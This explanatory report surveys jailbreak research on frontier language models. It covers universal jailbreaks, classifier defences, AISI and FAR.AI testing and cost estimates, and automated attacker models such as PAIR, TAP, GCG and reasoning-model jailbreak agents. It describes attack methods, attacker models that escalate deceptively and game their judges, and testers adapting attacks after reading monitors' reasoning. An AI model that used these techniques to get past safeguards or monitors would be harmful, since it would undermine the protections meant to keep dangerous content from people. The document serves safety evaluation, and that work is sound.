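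Testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, one technique that works on most of the harmful requests in a domain. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at AISI, explained why in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk for the research non-profit FAR.AI. He contrasted a model that once says something toxic with a technique that keeps producing accurate harmful information over the many exchanges a process needs. Somebody trying to make a weapon would have dozens of questions, including some that come up only when a step goes wrong. An attacker who needed a new trick for each question would spend most of the time on jailbreaking and would set off a lot of alarms.

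A jailbreak can count as "universal" even if it fails on some questions. If it just meets a common threshold of 75%, an attacker with 20 questions would on average get no useful answer to five of them, and those five might include the hard ones.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic ran the best-known early test of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one for users' messages and one for the model's replies. The researchers trained both on artificial examples that language models generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic then invited outsiders to attack a Claude model protected by a prototype of the system. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten.

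Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the test, and nobody won the full prize. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be usable as a product, and it was expensive to run.

Anthropic then rebuilt the system, and the new version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone. People often quote the 0.38-point increase together with the 3,000 hours of testing, but that testing was done on the earlier version. In an automated test of the rebuilt version with 10,000 machine-written attacks, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% when the model had no classifiers. Anthropic put the rebuilt version online as a public challenge in February 2025, and within days four participants got through all its levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

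The classifiers are still useful, because an attack that takes skilled people days of work is much less of a threat than one that anyone can copy from a forum. Anthropic deployed Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Davies, AISI has found attacks on them and helped to fix the weaknesses.

The successor is *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The first system evaluated a reply without the question, so a harmful reply disguised as the question instructed could seem innocent. The new one evaluates both together. To save money, a cheap check runs on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. Part of the system uses the model's internal activity, which is harder to disguise than text. Cunningham and colleagues reported more than 1,700 hours of red teaming and a refusal rate of 0.05% on real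 traffic. The next month AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### How long expert attackers need

The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaking times are the best public record of how the difficulty has changed. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), still its only edition as of October 2026, compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, jailbreaking the later model took about 40 times as much expert effort. Davies put the times at roughly ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second.

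The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a 40-fold improvement between model generations, which somewhat overstates the result. Davies said his team broke the first model with a public attack they already knew, so the ten minutes were mostly the time it took to try it. The seven hours for the second model included finding an attack that worked. Part of the ratio therefore reflects whether a suitable attack was already known. The comparison also rests on one pair of models, and Davies called time a "pretty rough metric".

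His other comparisons help explain why reports about jailbreaks disagree so much. For one model, his team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about half an hour to about five hours. So a company can truthfully report a strong result for biology even if somebody has posted an easy jailbreak of the same model on another subject.

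Davies attributed the improvement to money and effort spent on safeguards. In a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a company that organises red-teaming contests, more capable models resisted attacks somewhat better, but capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (Davies gives an R² of 0.097). Some people had expected smarter models to understand what an attacker was doing and resist it.

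Newer evidence suggests that experts still need several hours to get past a well-defended model's safeguards. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which carries New York Times reporting from May, Davies's team got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model to give hacking tips in about six hours. That test covered a different subject and probably used a different rule for success, so its result can't extend the earlier trend.

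### What OpenAI let AISI see

Developers sometimes give expert testers access that a real attacker would not have. From May 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public, a version of the model with some of its guardrails removed, and its internal policy on what counted as misuse. The testers could also read the chain of thought of the models that monitored conversations, so they could see why a monitor had flagged an attack and change the attack accordingly. OpenAI switched off some layers of protection so that AISI could probe the others, and it disabled the system that bans accounts.

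Teams from OpenAI and AISI met about once a week through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response to some, OpenAI changed the product or how it enforced its policies, and in response to others, it trained its classifiers further. OpenAI also turned AISI's universal jailbreaks into a test set for its monitors. Separately, it ran three other campaigns on its biological safeguards, with more than 5,000 hours of testing.

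By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks that evaded the full moderation system, but developing them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI concludes that monitoring would probably catch a real attacker and eventually lead to a ban. This is a plausible inference, but AISI's work didn't test it because bans were disabled. An attacker who spread the attempts over many accounts might set off few warnings on each, and the monitoring might not link the accounts.

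AISI's arrangement with OpenAI was good for finding and fixing weaknesses but less suited to comparing companies, because the access and the attacks changed from week to week. A comparison needs the same attacks on every model, even if those attacks are less effective.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI ran such a comparison in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceX's Grok 4.5. The threat model was an attacker with ordinary access to the models and a set of publicly known tricks.

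FAR.AI assembled 67 attack techniques, most of them from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and a few of its own. Twenty-three were ways of framing a request, such as hiding it inside a document for the model to complete. The rest added to that framing, for instance by giving the model a persona, changing the encoding or scripting a second message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI generated 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer used their judgement to choose another 500.

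The 360 forbidden requests were spread evenly over chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half included an explicit harmful purpose. The other half were technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whoever asked, and outside experts reviewed these. Timm and colleagues rejected questions that became innocent once the stated purpose was removed. For example, a question about getting a gun to shoot a crowd becomes a question about getting a gun, which has many lawful answers.

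Running every combination on every request would have taken too many runs, so the testing had three rounds. The first round tried each combination on eight requests from a domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four. The second tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least 12. The third used all 72 requests in the domain, and a combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of them (75%).

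| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average spending per jailbreak found at random | Estimated cost of finding one, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; above $14,200 in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; above $14,200 in biology |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every domain |
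| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every domain |

Of the combinations the expert chose, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert had not tuned any of them to a particular model, and mostly exploited the same weaknesses that random search had found. None were universal jailbreaks for the other two models or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

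Automated judges decided which attacks had worked by scoring each reply on whether it complied, whether it was relevant and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. When FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 replies by hand, they found that the judges had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the totals in the table are probably too low. Nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were correct, so a confident but wrong answer could count as a success. This matters a lot for chemistry but less for ranking the models.

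When FAR.AI used no jailbreak, Claude Fable 5's service blocked every forbidden request before the model wrote anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked most of the biological and cyber requests at that stage but hardly any of the chemical ones, so the refusals in chemistry came mainly from later in the process. The two models have the same score but apparently different defences. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical questions at least once when FAR.AI asked each one ten times without a jailbreak.

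Biology was the exception for the weaker models. In the expert-guided test, Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology and the later Grok 4.5 had none, while the counts in the other domains stayed about the same or rose. This fits Davies's view that protection improves in the domains where developers invest and does not spread to others by itself. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says that $58 was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain, but Grok 4.5's biological safeguards held by the technical report's standard for a universal jailbreak.

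### Where the dollar figures come from

FAR.AI calculated the $58 figure by dividing what it had spent on random attacks against Grok 4.5 by the 63 jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also made a second estimate for an attacker who wants only one jailbreak.

They imagined an attacker who takes combinations from the pool one at a time. The attacker tries each on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. A survivor gets a longer test of 103 requests in total, enough to distinguish a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time with reasonable confidence. The attacker stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is roughly

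price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one passes.

Timm and colleagues then adjust for near-duplicates. Ten versions of one trick are less useful to an attacker searching for weaknesses than ten unrelated tricks, so the adjustment raises the estimated cost of breaking a model with many similar weaknesses. With this second method, the estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 in the domains where it failed, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The headline figure of "under $300 each" is therefore right for average spending but somewhat low for an attacker who starts from nothing and needs one reliable technique.

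For models that never broke, the formula would divide by zero, so Timm and colleagues use the rule of three. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. With 1,000 random combinations and no success, the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 combinations on average. The cost of that search gives the lower bound of $14,200.

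The average cost is a poor guide to what one lucky attacker would spend. If exactly 3 in 1,000 combinations produce a universal jailbreak, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100, for less than a third of the average cost.

The bound also depends more on how much FAR.AI searched than on how strong each model is. It is $14,200 for both Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 in biology. It doesn't change if the attacker skips the cheap first screen, although the other estimates become about five to eleven times higher. If FAR.AI had run ten times as many combinations and still found nothing, the bound would be much higher even though the models were the same. A fair reading is that breaking Claude by this method costs more than $14,200, not that $14,200 is enough to break it.

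The test covered only attacks that were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which use the target's replies to improve the next attempt, because they cost too much to run at this scale. They acknowledge that such attacks can work best against the most robust models. AISI's six-hour success in May was probably against GPT-5.5, which AISI had evaluated a few weeks earlier. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations worked against that model. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which took skilled people time to build.

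FAR.AI mostly draws conclusions about the weakest safeguards, where its evidence is strongest. It defines a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which a model should resist readily available attacks that other companies' products already stop. Failing this standard shows that better engineering was available, though passing it proves little. The worry is that an attacker who meets a refusal will try another company's model, and models that anyone can download make this worse. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time, using a public jailbreak written for its predecessor. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the forbidden questions for the leaderboard.

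FAR.AI promised to add new models as they came out, but the newest models in its July report are Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers later releases. In November 2026 it estimated a 1.4% chance that GPT-6.2 Astra would break in one attempt on chemical weapons, compared with 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI is still ahead of Google on this evidence. These percentages can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures, because a model that breaks on a few scattered attempts may have no universal jailbreak.

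### The cost of strictness

FAR.AI's test contained no harmless requests, so a chatbot that refused everything would have tied for first. Claude Fable 5 blocked 100% of the forbidden requests, but the leaderboard doesn't show customers how often it would also refuse harmless requests from people such as students and vaccine researchers.

A classifier typically scores each message by how harmful it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. Lowering that threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate users, because a question about how a toxin acts on nerves looks much the same from a poisoner and a pharmacologist. A better classifier separates attackers from legitimate users more cleanly, but the developer still has to choose a threshold.

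Harmless messages vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a small error rate blocks many harmless messages. Suppose ten in every million messages are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.38% of the others refuses about 3,800 harmless messages to stop at most ten dangerous ones. At 0.05%, the refusal rate Anthropic reported for its later system, the number falls to about 500. That many wrongful refusals may well be justified if one of the ten could lead to an outbreak, but they are harder to justify if the classifier is only preventing a mildly embarrassing joke.

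The average can also hide a high rate of wrongful refusals among a small group of users. If one message in a thousand is about advanced virology, and all the wrongful refusals fall on those messages, then an overall rate of 0.05% means that half of the virologists' questions go unanswered.

Several organisations now publish results for both sides of the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Scale Labs' FORTRESS leaderboard gives each model one score for harmful answers and another for refusing harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public tests of this balance with a new test of whether refusals hold up against common jailbreaks. A single combined score is convenient, but it depends on how much weight preventing an attack gets relative to avoiding needless refusals, and a hospital and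 a games company would choose different weights.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report wrongful refusals on shared sets of harmless questions, alongside safeguard performance for each type of biological risk. It also recommends trusted-access programmes, in which a company relaxes restrictions for researchers after checking their identity and purpose. This would help virologists, but it makes security depend more on the identity check and less on the classifier, and a researcher's stolen account would be more useful to an attacker than any jailbreak. The paper therefore recommends extra oversight wherever a company loosens the model's own restrictions.

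## How can one language model be used to attack another?

FAR.AI chose the attacks for its leaderboard in advance, so a refusal did not change the next attack. Researchers can also use a second language model as the attacker. It writes its own prompts and, in many methods, reads the target's replies before trying again.

An attacker writes a prompt, a target answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer is harmful. The attacker and the target are usually both language models. The judge can be a language model, a small classifier, or a few lines of code that look for a phone number. A program runs this loop thousands of times and reports the attack success rate, the share of attempts the judge counts as successes.

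The attacker might send the chatbot that explains laboratory protocols a forbidden request disguised as a homework question. If the chatbot refuses, the judge scores the reply zero. The simplest methods stop there. In others, the attacker receives the refusal and writes a new disguise. In the most computationally intensive methods, researchers use thousands of scores to retrain the attacker.

### Half a million questions for one chatbot

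*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large test of this idea, and much later work builds on it. The target was a chatbot made from Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (weights). A prompt told the chatbot how to behave, but it had none of the refusal training that commercial chatbots now get. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt. To judge the replies, the researchers trained a much smaller version of Gopher on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. It estimated the probability that each reply was offensive, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as a successful attack.

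The researchers tried four ways of getting the attacker to write questions. The simplest was zero-shot generation, which means asking a model to do something without showing it any examples. They gave Gopher the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list until they had half a million questions that no person had needed to write. Most were small talk, but 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

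In few-shot generation, each new prompt included five questions from the zero-shot batch as examples. The sampling heavily favoured questions that had worked. It was about 3,000 times as likely to pick a question whose reply had scored 0.9 as one whose reply had scored 0.1.

For supervised learning, the researchers fine-tuned the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had worked. For reinforcement learning, they had this fine-tuned attacker write new questions and kept adjusting it to make high-scoring questions more likely. They ran reinforcement learning with three strengths of a penalty that keeps the attacker close to its starting point.

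| Method | Replies judged offensive | Questions judged offensive | Three-word sequences that were unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, middle penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |

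Methods lower in the table succeed more often but produce less varied questions. For comparison, questions that paid people had written to provoke chatbots drew offensive replies 11.7% of the time. The attacker could be smaller than the target. A version of Gopher with 7 billion parameters drew offensive replies 4.3% of the time with zero-shot generation.

Perez and colleagues could use the same loop to look for other harms by changing the attacker's prompt and the judge. When the attacker asked for phone numbers, a simple pattern-matcher found one in 3,206 of 100,000 replies. Some were real helplines that the chatbot gave out in the wrong context, and in one reply it gave a hospital's number as its own. Another check found 1,709 replies that copied at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. The training data also suggested the cause of some failures. For example, the chatbot kept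 telling a joke about dyslexic people, and the researchers found that joke 546 times in the data.

The loop finds only failures that its judge can detect, though. A judge trained to detect insults would miss a polite but dangerous answer about explosives.

### The reward and the penalty

Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker to make a number as large as possible. In simplified form, the number that Perez and colleagues used is

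(1 − α) × E[R] − α × KL(attacker, starting model).

The reward R for one question was −log(1 − r), where r is the judge's probability that the reply is offensive. R was about 0.7 at r = 0.5, 2.3 at r = 0.9 and 4.6 at r = 0.99, so the attacker gained by drawing replies that the judge was more certain were offensive. Any output without a question mark received a reward of −3, which stopped the attacker from drifting into other kinds of text.

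E means the average over the questions the attacker currently tends to write. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attacker's word-by-word probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and it grows when the attacker gives high probability to words that the starting model would rarely have chosen. The weight α sets how heavily this drift is penalised. The three reinforcement-learning rows in the table correspond to weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3.

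With the weakest penalty, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot gave creepy answers when asked what it would do if nobody could see it.

This happens because the formula uses an average. Suppose an attacker knows two tactics, one that works 62% of the time and another that works 60%. Mixing them gives a success rate between 60% and 62%, so the attacker scores highest by always using the first. Training therefore pushes the attacker to drop the second tactic, even though it works nearly as often and may expose a completely different fault.

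The penalty for drifting from the starting model helps preserve a mix of tactics when they work about equally well. If the starting model used two such tactics equally and the penalty is weighted a tenth as much as the reward for success, the best mixture is about 55% to 45%. But if the tactics work 90% and 30% of the time, the same penalty leaves the weaker one with about 0.2% of the attempts. A penalty strong enough to keep the weaker tactic in regular use would also keep the attacker from learning much.

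### Two attackers

Suppose the protocol chatbot has ten separate weaknesses, and two attackers each send it 1,000 prompts. Attacker A succeeds 900 times, always with the same disguise. Attacker B succeeds 300 times, but with eight different disguises. A is three times as good as B when measured by attack success rate.

The developer then fixes the weaknesses that each attacker found, which means one repair for A and eight for B. If the developer makes only the repair from A's results and reruns A to check, A's success rate drops to nearly zero and the chatbot looks safe, although nine of its ten weaknesses remain.

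Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, measured the same problem at OpenAI. When they trained an attacker solely to succeed against GPT-4 Turbo, it succeeded 96% of the time, but its attacks were almost copies of one another, scoring 0.02 for diversity. An untrained attacker scored 0.24 for diversity but succeeded 1% of the time.

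### Searching without retraining

Several methods organise the attacker's attempts better without changing the attacker itself. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and the judge scores the reply. If the attack fails, the attacker uses its prompt, the reply and the score to write an improved prompt. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes this work, reports that a jailbreak typically takes fewer than twenty queries. PAIR needs only the target's replies, so anyone with an account can run it.

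PAIR can use up its attempts refining an approach that doesn't work. TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, writes several variations at each step, scores the target's replies, drops the weakest branches and expands the rest. In one recent set-up, the search wrote three variations of each surviving prompt, kept the best four and went three levels deep, which gives at most 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 prompts from a single starting point. Like PAIR, TAP needs only the target's replies, but it selects for the highest score, and nothing in the method directs it toward a second kind of weakness once it has found one.

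*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) searches for a varied set of attacks. It uses a grid whose axes might be kind of harm and style of attack, and keeps the best prompt found so far in each cell. In each round, the program picks a stored prompt and another cell, and a language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. The target model replies to the new prompt, which replaces the one already in the cell if a judge prefers its result. This works because an attack that succeeds in one cell can often be adapted to another. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that a prompt that works for planning a crime may need only small changes to work for hacking.

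If the grid has ten harms and ten styles, an attacker that uses only one style can fill at most ten of its hundred cells. But somebody has to choose the rows and columns, and the search won't record any style of attack that the grid leaves out.

GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, works differently, because it does not use a language model as its attacker. It adds a string of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) to a forbidden request and changes them to make a chosen opening, usually an agreeable one, more likely. If t is that opening and x is the whole prompt, GCG tries to reduce

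−log P(t | x),

where P is the probability that the target gives to t after reading x. The gradient, a calculation that runs backwards through the target's weights, estimates which token swaps would help most. GCG tries a number of them, keeps the best and repeats.

GCG's calculation requires the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release. An attacker can run GCG on an open model instead, and the resulting attack sometimes works on a closed model too. GCG is also slow. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) needed about 20 minutes on a specialised processor to produce one attack on a small model. The attacks usually look like gibberish, so they are little help in predicting what a real user might type.

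### Letting a model write the goals

Beutel and colleagues went back to training the attacker but split the job into two steps. First, a language model writes a long list of different goals, such as getting a chatbot to explain how to launder money, or takes them from an old collection of hostile prompts. For each goal, it also writes a yes-or-no question that a judge can use to assess the target's reply, such as whether the text explains in detail how to launder money. The researchers then train one attacker on all the goals.

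Different goals turned out not to be enough, because the attacker would ask for a satirical newspaper column about one crime and then for a satirical newspaper column about another. So the researchers had it attack each goal several times in a row and paid it for changing its approach. The reward for each attack multiplies four scores:

success × closeness to an example × difference from earlier attacks × a discount for length.

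The closeness score applies only to the first attack in a series, and the difference score only to later ones. Because the scores are multiplied, a high one can't make up for a very low one. An attack that is certain to work but nearly copies an earlier one might score 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1, while a less reliable attack with a new approach might score 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. To measure difference, the researchers turned each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, removed the part that reflects the subject, and compared what was left, which mostly reflects style.

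Against GPT-4 Turbo, the full method succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 96% for the attacker trained only to succeed. Its attacks were more varied in style, scoring 0.48 against the other attacker's 0.05. The researchers also tried *prompt injection*, which hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system follows them against its user's wishes. The full method succeeded in 35% of these attempts, compared with 2% for an untrained attacker.

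The 79% figure counts replies that OpenAI's general content filter flagged, whatever goal the attacker had been assigned. The success rate was only about 3% when measured by whether the target did the specific thing asked for. The attacker had mostly learned to trigger the filter regardless of its assigned goal. The prompt injection results are better evidence for the method because success there was measured only by whether the attack achieved its specific goal.

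Any attacker model trained on a judge's scores may learn to fool the judge instead of the target. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), a classifier gave a 99% probability of toxicity to a harmless reply explaining why a cat can't be a friend.

| Method | How it looks for attacks | What it needs from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (Perez and colleagues) | Retrains the attacker on the judge's scores | Text replies to a great many prompts |
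| PAIR | Rewrites one prompt after each failure | A few dozen text replies at most |
| TAP | Grows several versions and drops the weakest | Text replies |
| Rainbow Teaming | Fills a grid of harms and attack styles | Text replies |
| GCG | Swaps tokens, guided by gradients | The weights, or those of a similar model |
| Generated goals and rewards (Beutel and colleagues) | Retrains the attacker and pays it for variety | Text replies to a great many prompts |

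### HarmBench

By early 2024 there were many such methods and no good way to rank them. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different test procedures in the papers they surveyed, with little overlap in the methods compared. Even the length at which a tester cut off the target's replies could change the reported success rate by up to 30%.

HarmBench was their attempt at a common test. Of its 510 harmful behaviours, 110 include an image and another 100 come with a passage of background text, to make the request harder to satisfy with a search engine. One of the researchers spent ten minutes searching for each of 20 behaviours with background text and found none of them online, compared with about half of those from two earlier collections. HarmBench also fixes the length of the replies and supplies a judge, which the researchers checked against awkward cases such as a reply that refuses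 and then complies. An attempt counts as a success even if the answer is wrong, because HarmBench measures willingness and not skill. For example, a model that tries to write malicious code fails the test even if it writes the code badly.

HarmBench tested 18 attack methods against 33 models. None of the attacks worked on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one. Within a family, larger models were no harder to break than smaller ones, but families differed widely, so training seemed to matter much more than size.

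The researchers also trained a small model to resist GCG. GCG succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B, one of the most resistant open models at the time. The improvement was smaller against PAIR and TAP, whose prompts look nothing like GCG's. A model trained on one kind of attack mostly learns to resist that kind.

HarmBench no longer works as the common test it was meant to be, although reviewers still describe it as a standard, including in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they score too close to the top for the results to be informative. Researchers now tend to write their own lists of requests. FAR.AI wrote 360 for its leaderboard, and Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver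 (2025) wrote 70 for *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* after finding that two older collections contained repetitions and nonsense. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, kept a scoring scale like HarmBench's but used 7,826 requests from another collection. The field again largely lacks a common test, as it did before HarmBench, although its judges have improved.

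### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR and TAP need a program around the attacker that controls when it rewrites its prompts and which ones it keeps. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, can do much of that planning themselves. Hagendorff and colleagues gave four of them a written instruction to jailbreak another model and then did not intervene. Each attacker opened with a greeting and had ten turns of conversation with each of nine targets. It could plan in its chain of thought, which the target never saw. It typically began with something harmless, built up a friendly tone, and moved gradually towards the forbidden subject.

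The study's headline success rate was 97.14%, meaning that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one attacker got at least one target to give an answer with the highest harm score. With four attackers and nine targets, each request had 36 conversations in which to succeed. If each conversation had an independent 10% chance of success, the expected rate would be 1 − 0.9³⁶, or about 98%, so a fairly weak attack would produce a similar figure.

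Among the attacking models, DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer from at least one target for 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini for 87% and Qwen3 for only 13%. Qwen3 did poorly partly because it repeatedly revealed its strategy to the target and sometimes confused its role with the target's. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring answers to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 3%. When asked directly for the forbidden material, no target gave a top-scoring answer to more than about 4% of the requests, so the conversations made a large difference.

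Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each more capable generation of models gets better at breaking other models' safeguards. The experiment supports part of this, since a non-expert with one written instruction could do what used to take a skilled person or a complicated program. But the instruction listed persuasion strategies, and the attacking models mostly used those rather than inventing their own. The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 4 Sonnet also suggests that the developer's work on safeguards matters at least as much as the attacking model's intelligence.

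The attacking models' own safety training also interfered with the attacks. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes identified the material it had obtained as harmful and withdrew from the conversation on ethical grounds. Researchers who want to avoid this usually choose an attacker without safety training.

### Claude under four kinds of attack

Those targets are all old now, but Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested much newer ones. The first round covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and a second round some months later added Fable 5.1. The study's 7,826 requests, termed "harmful intents," cover ten categories, from cybercrime and child safety to insults and bad medical advice. The attackers were open Qwen models with their refusals removed.

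Franco used four families of attack: TAP, PAIR, PAP and h4rm3l. PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts) rewrites a request once with a persuasive framing, such as an appeal to authority, without revising it in response to the reply. The h4rm3l attacks apply fixed disguises, such as encodings, split-up words or a role-play template.

A quick automatic scorer flagged possible successes during the attacks. Five judge models from five companies then evaluated each flagged reply, which counted as a success only if at least four of them rated it harmful. In the PAIR attacks on Opus 4.8, only 15.5% of the flagged replies met this standard.

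| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (tree search) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 7.66% | 4.70%, from a partial run | Not run |
| PAP (one persuasive rewrite) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| h4rm3l (fixed disguises) | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| TAP and PAP combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The fixed disguises rarely worked. In nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, they produced 80 confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. Attackers that read the reply and tried again did far better, and often succeeded quickly. Just over half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came at the first step.

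The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst overall, mainly because of PAP, a single persuasive rewrite that worked about 18 times as often on it as on Fable 5. Franco reads this as a real decline in resistance to persuasion. It may be, but a newer Qwen model attacked Fable 5.1, and nobody has rerun Fable 5 against that attacker. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success of every kind of attack by a similar amount, whereas TAP's rate rose much less than PAP's. But PAP depends entirely on how well the attacker writes one message, so a better writer might help it more than TAP, which makes the size of the change less believable than its direction.

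The models also differed in how often they answered. Opus 4.8 returned some text for 91% of the TAP and PAP attempts, Fable 5.1 for 76% and Fable 5 for 56%. Among the attempts that got an answer, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes largely from declining to engage. That advantage still matters, because an empty reply means the attack failed. In FAR.AI's tests, the service around Fable 5 blocked forbidden requests before the model wrote anything, and the empty replies here may have the same cause.

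The models were weak in different areas. Opus 4.8 failed on 26.7% of attempts involving phishing and ransomware, while both Fable models had failure rates at or near zero. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation, and Fable 5 had the highest failure rate of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. A company choosing between the models would learn more from these figures than from the overall ranking.

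The study overstates its results when it calls the models "reliably breakable". Someone who used TAP to get an answer to one particular question would fail more than nine times in ten. The results are also consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a single universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, because Franco counts every request that any tailored prompt could unlock. FAR.AI also tested only weapons and cyber threats, where companies put most of their effort.

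### Attackers that learn from the best models

Franco's attackers were off-the-shelf models. Training a model specifically to attack can make it much stronger at this, even if it is small. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a review with later updates, describes trained "investigator" models with only a billion parameters that can jailbreak far larger ones.

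However, an attacker model is hard to train when the target resists almost every attack. Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely, so it needs some successes to begin with. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two existing training methods never found a working prompt injection against the leading models, so every attempt earned a reward of zero and the attacker had nothing to learn from.

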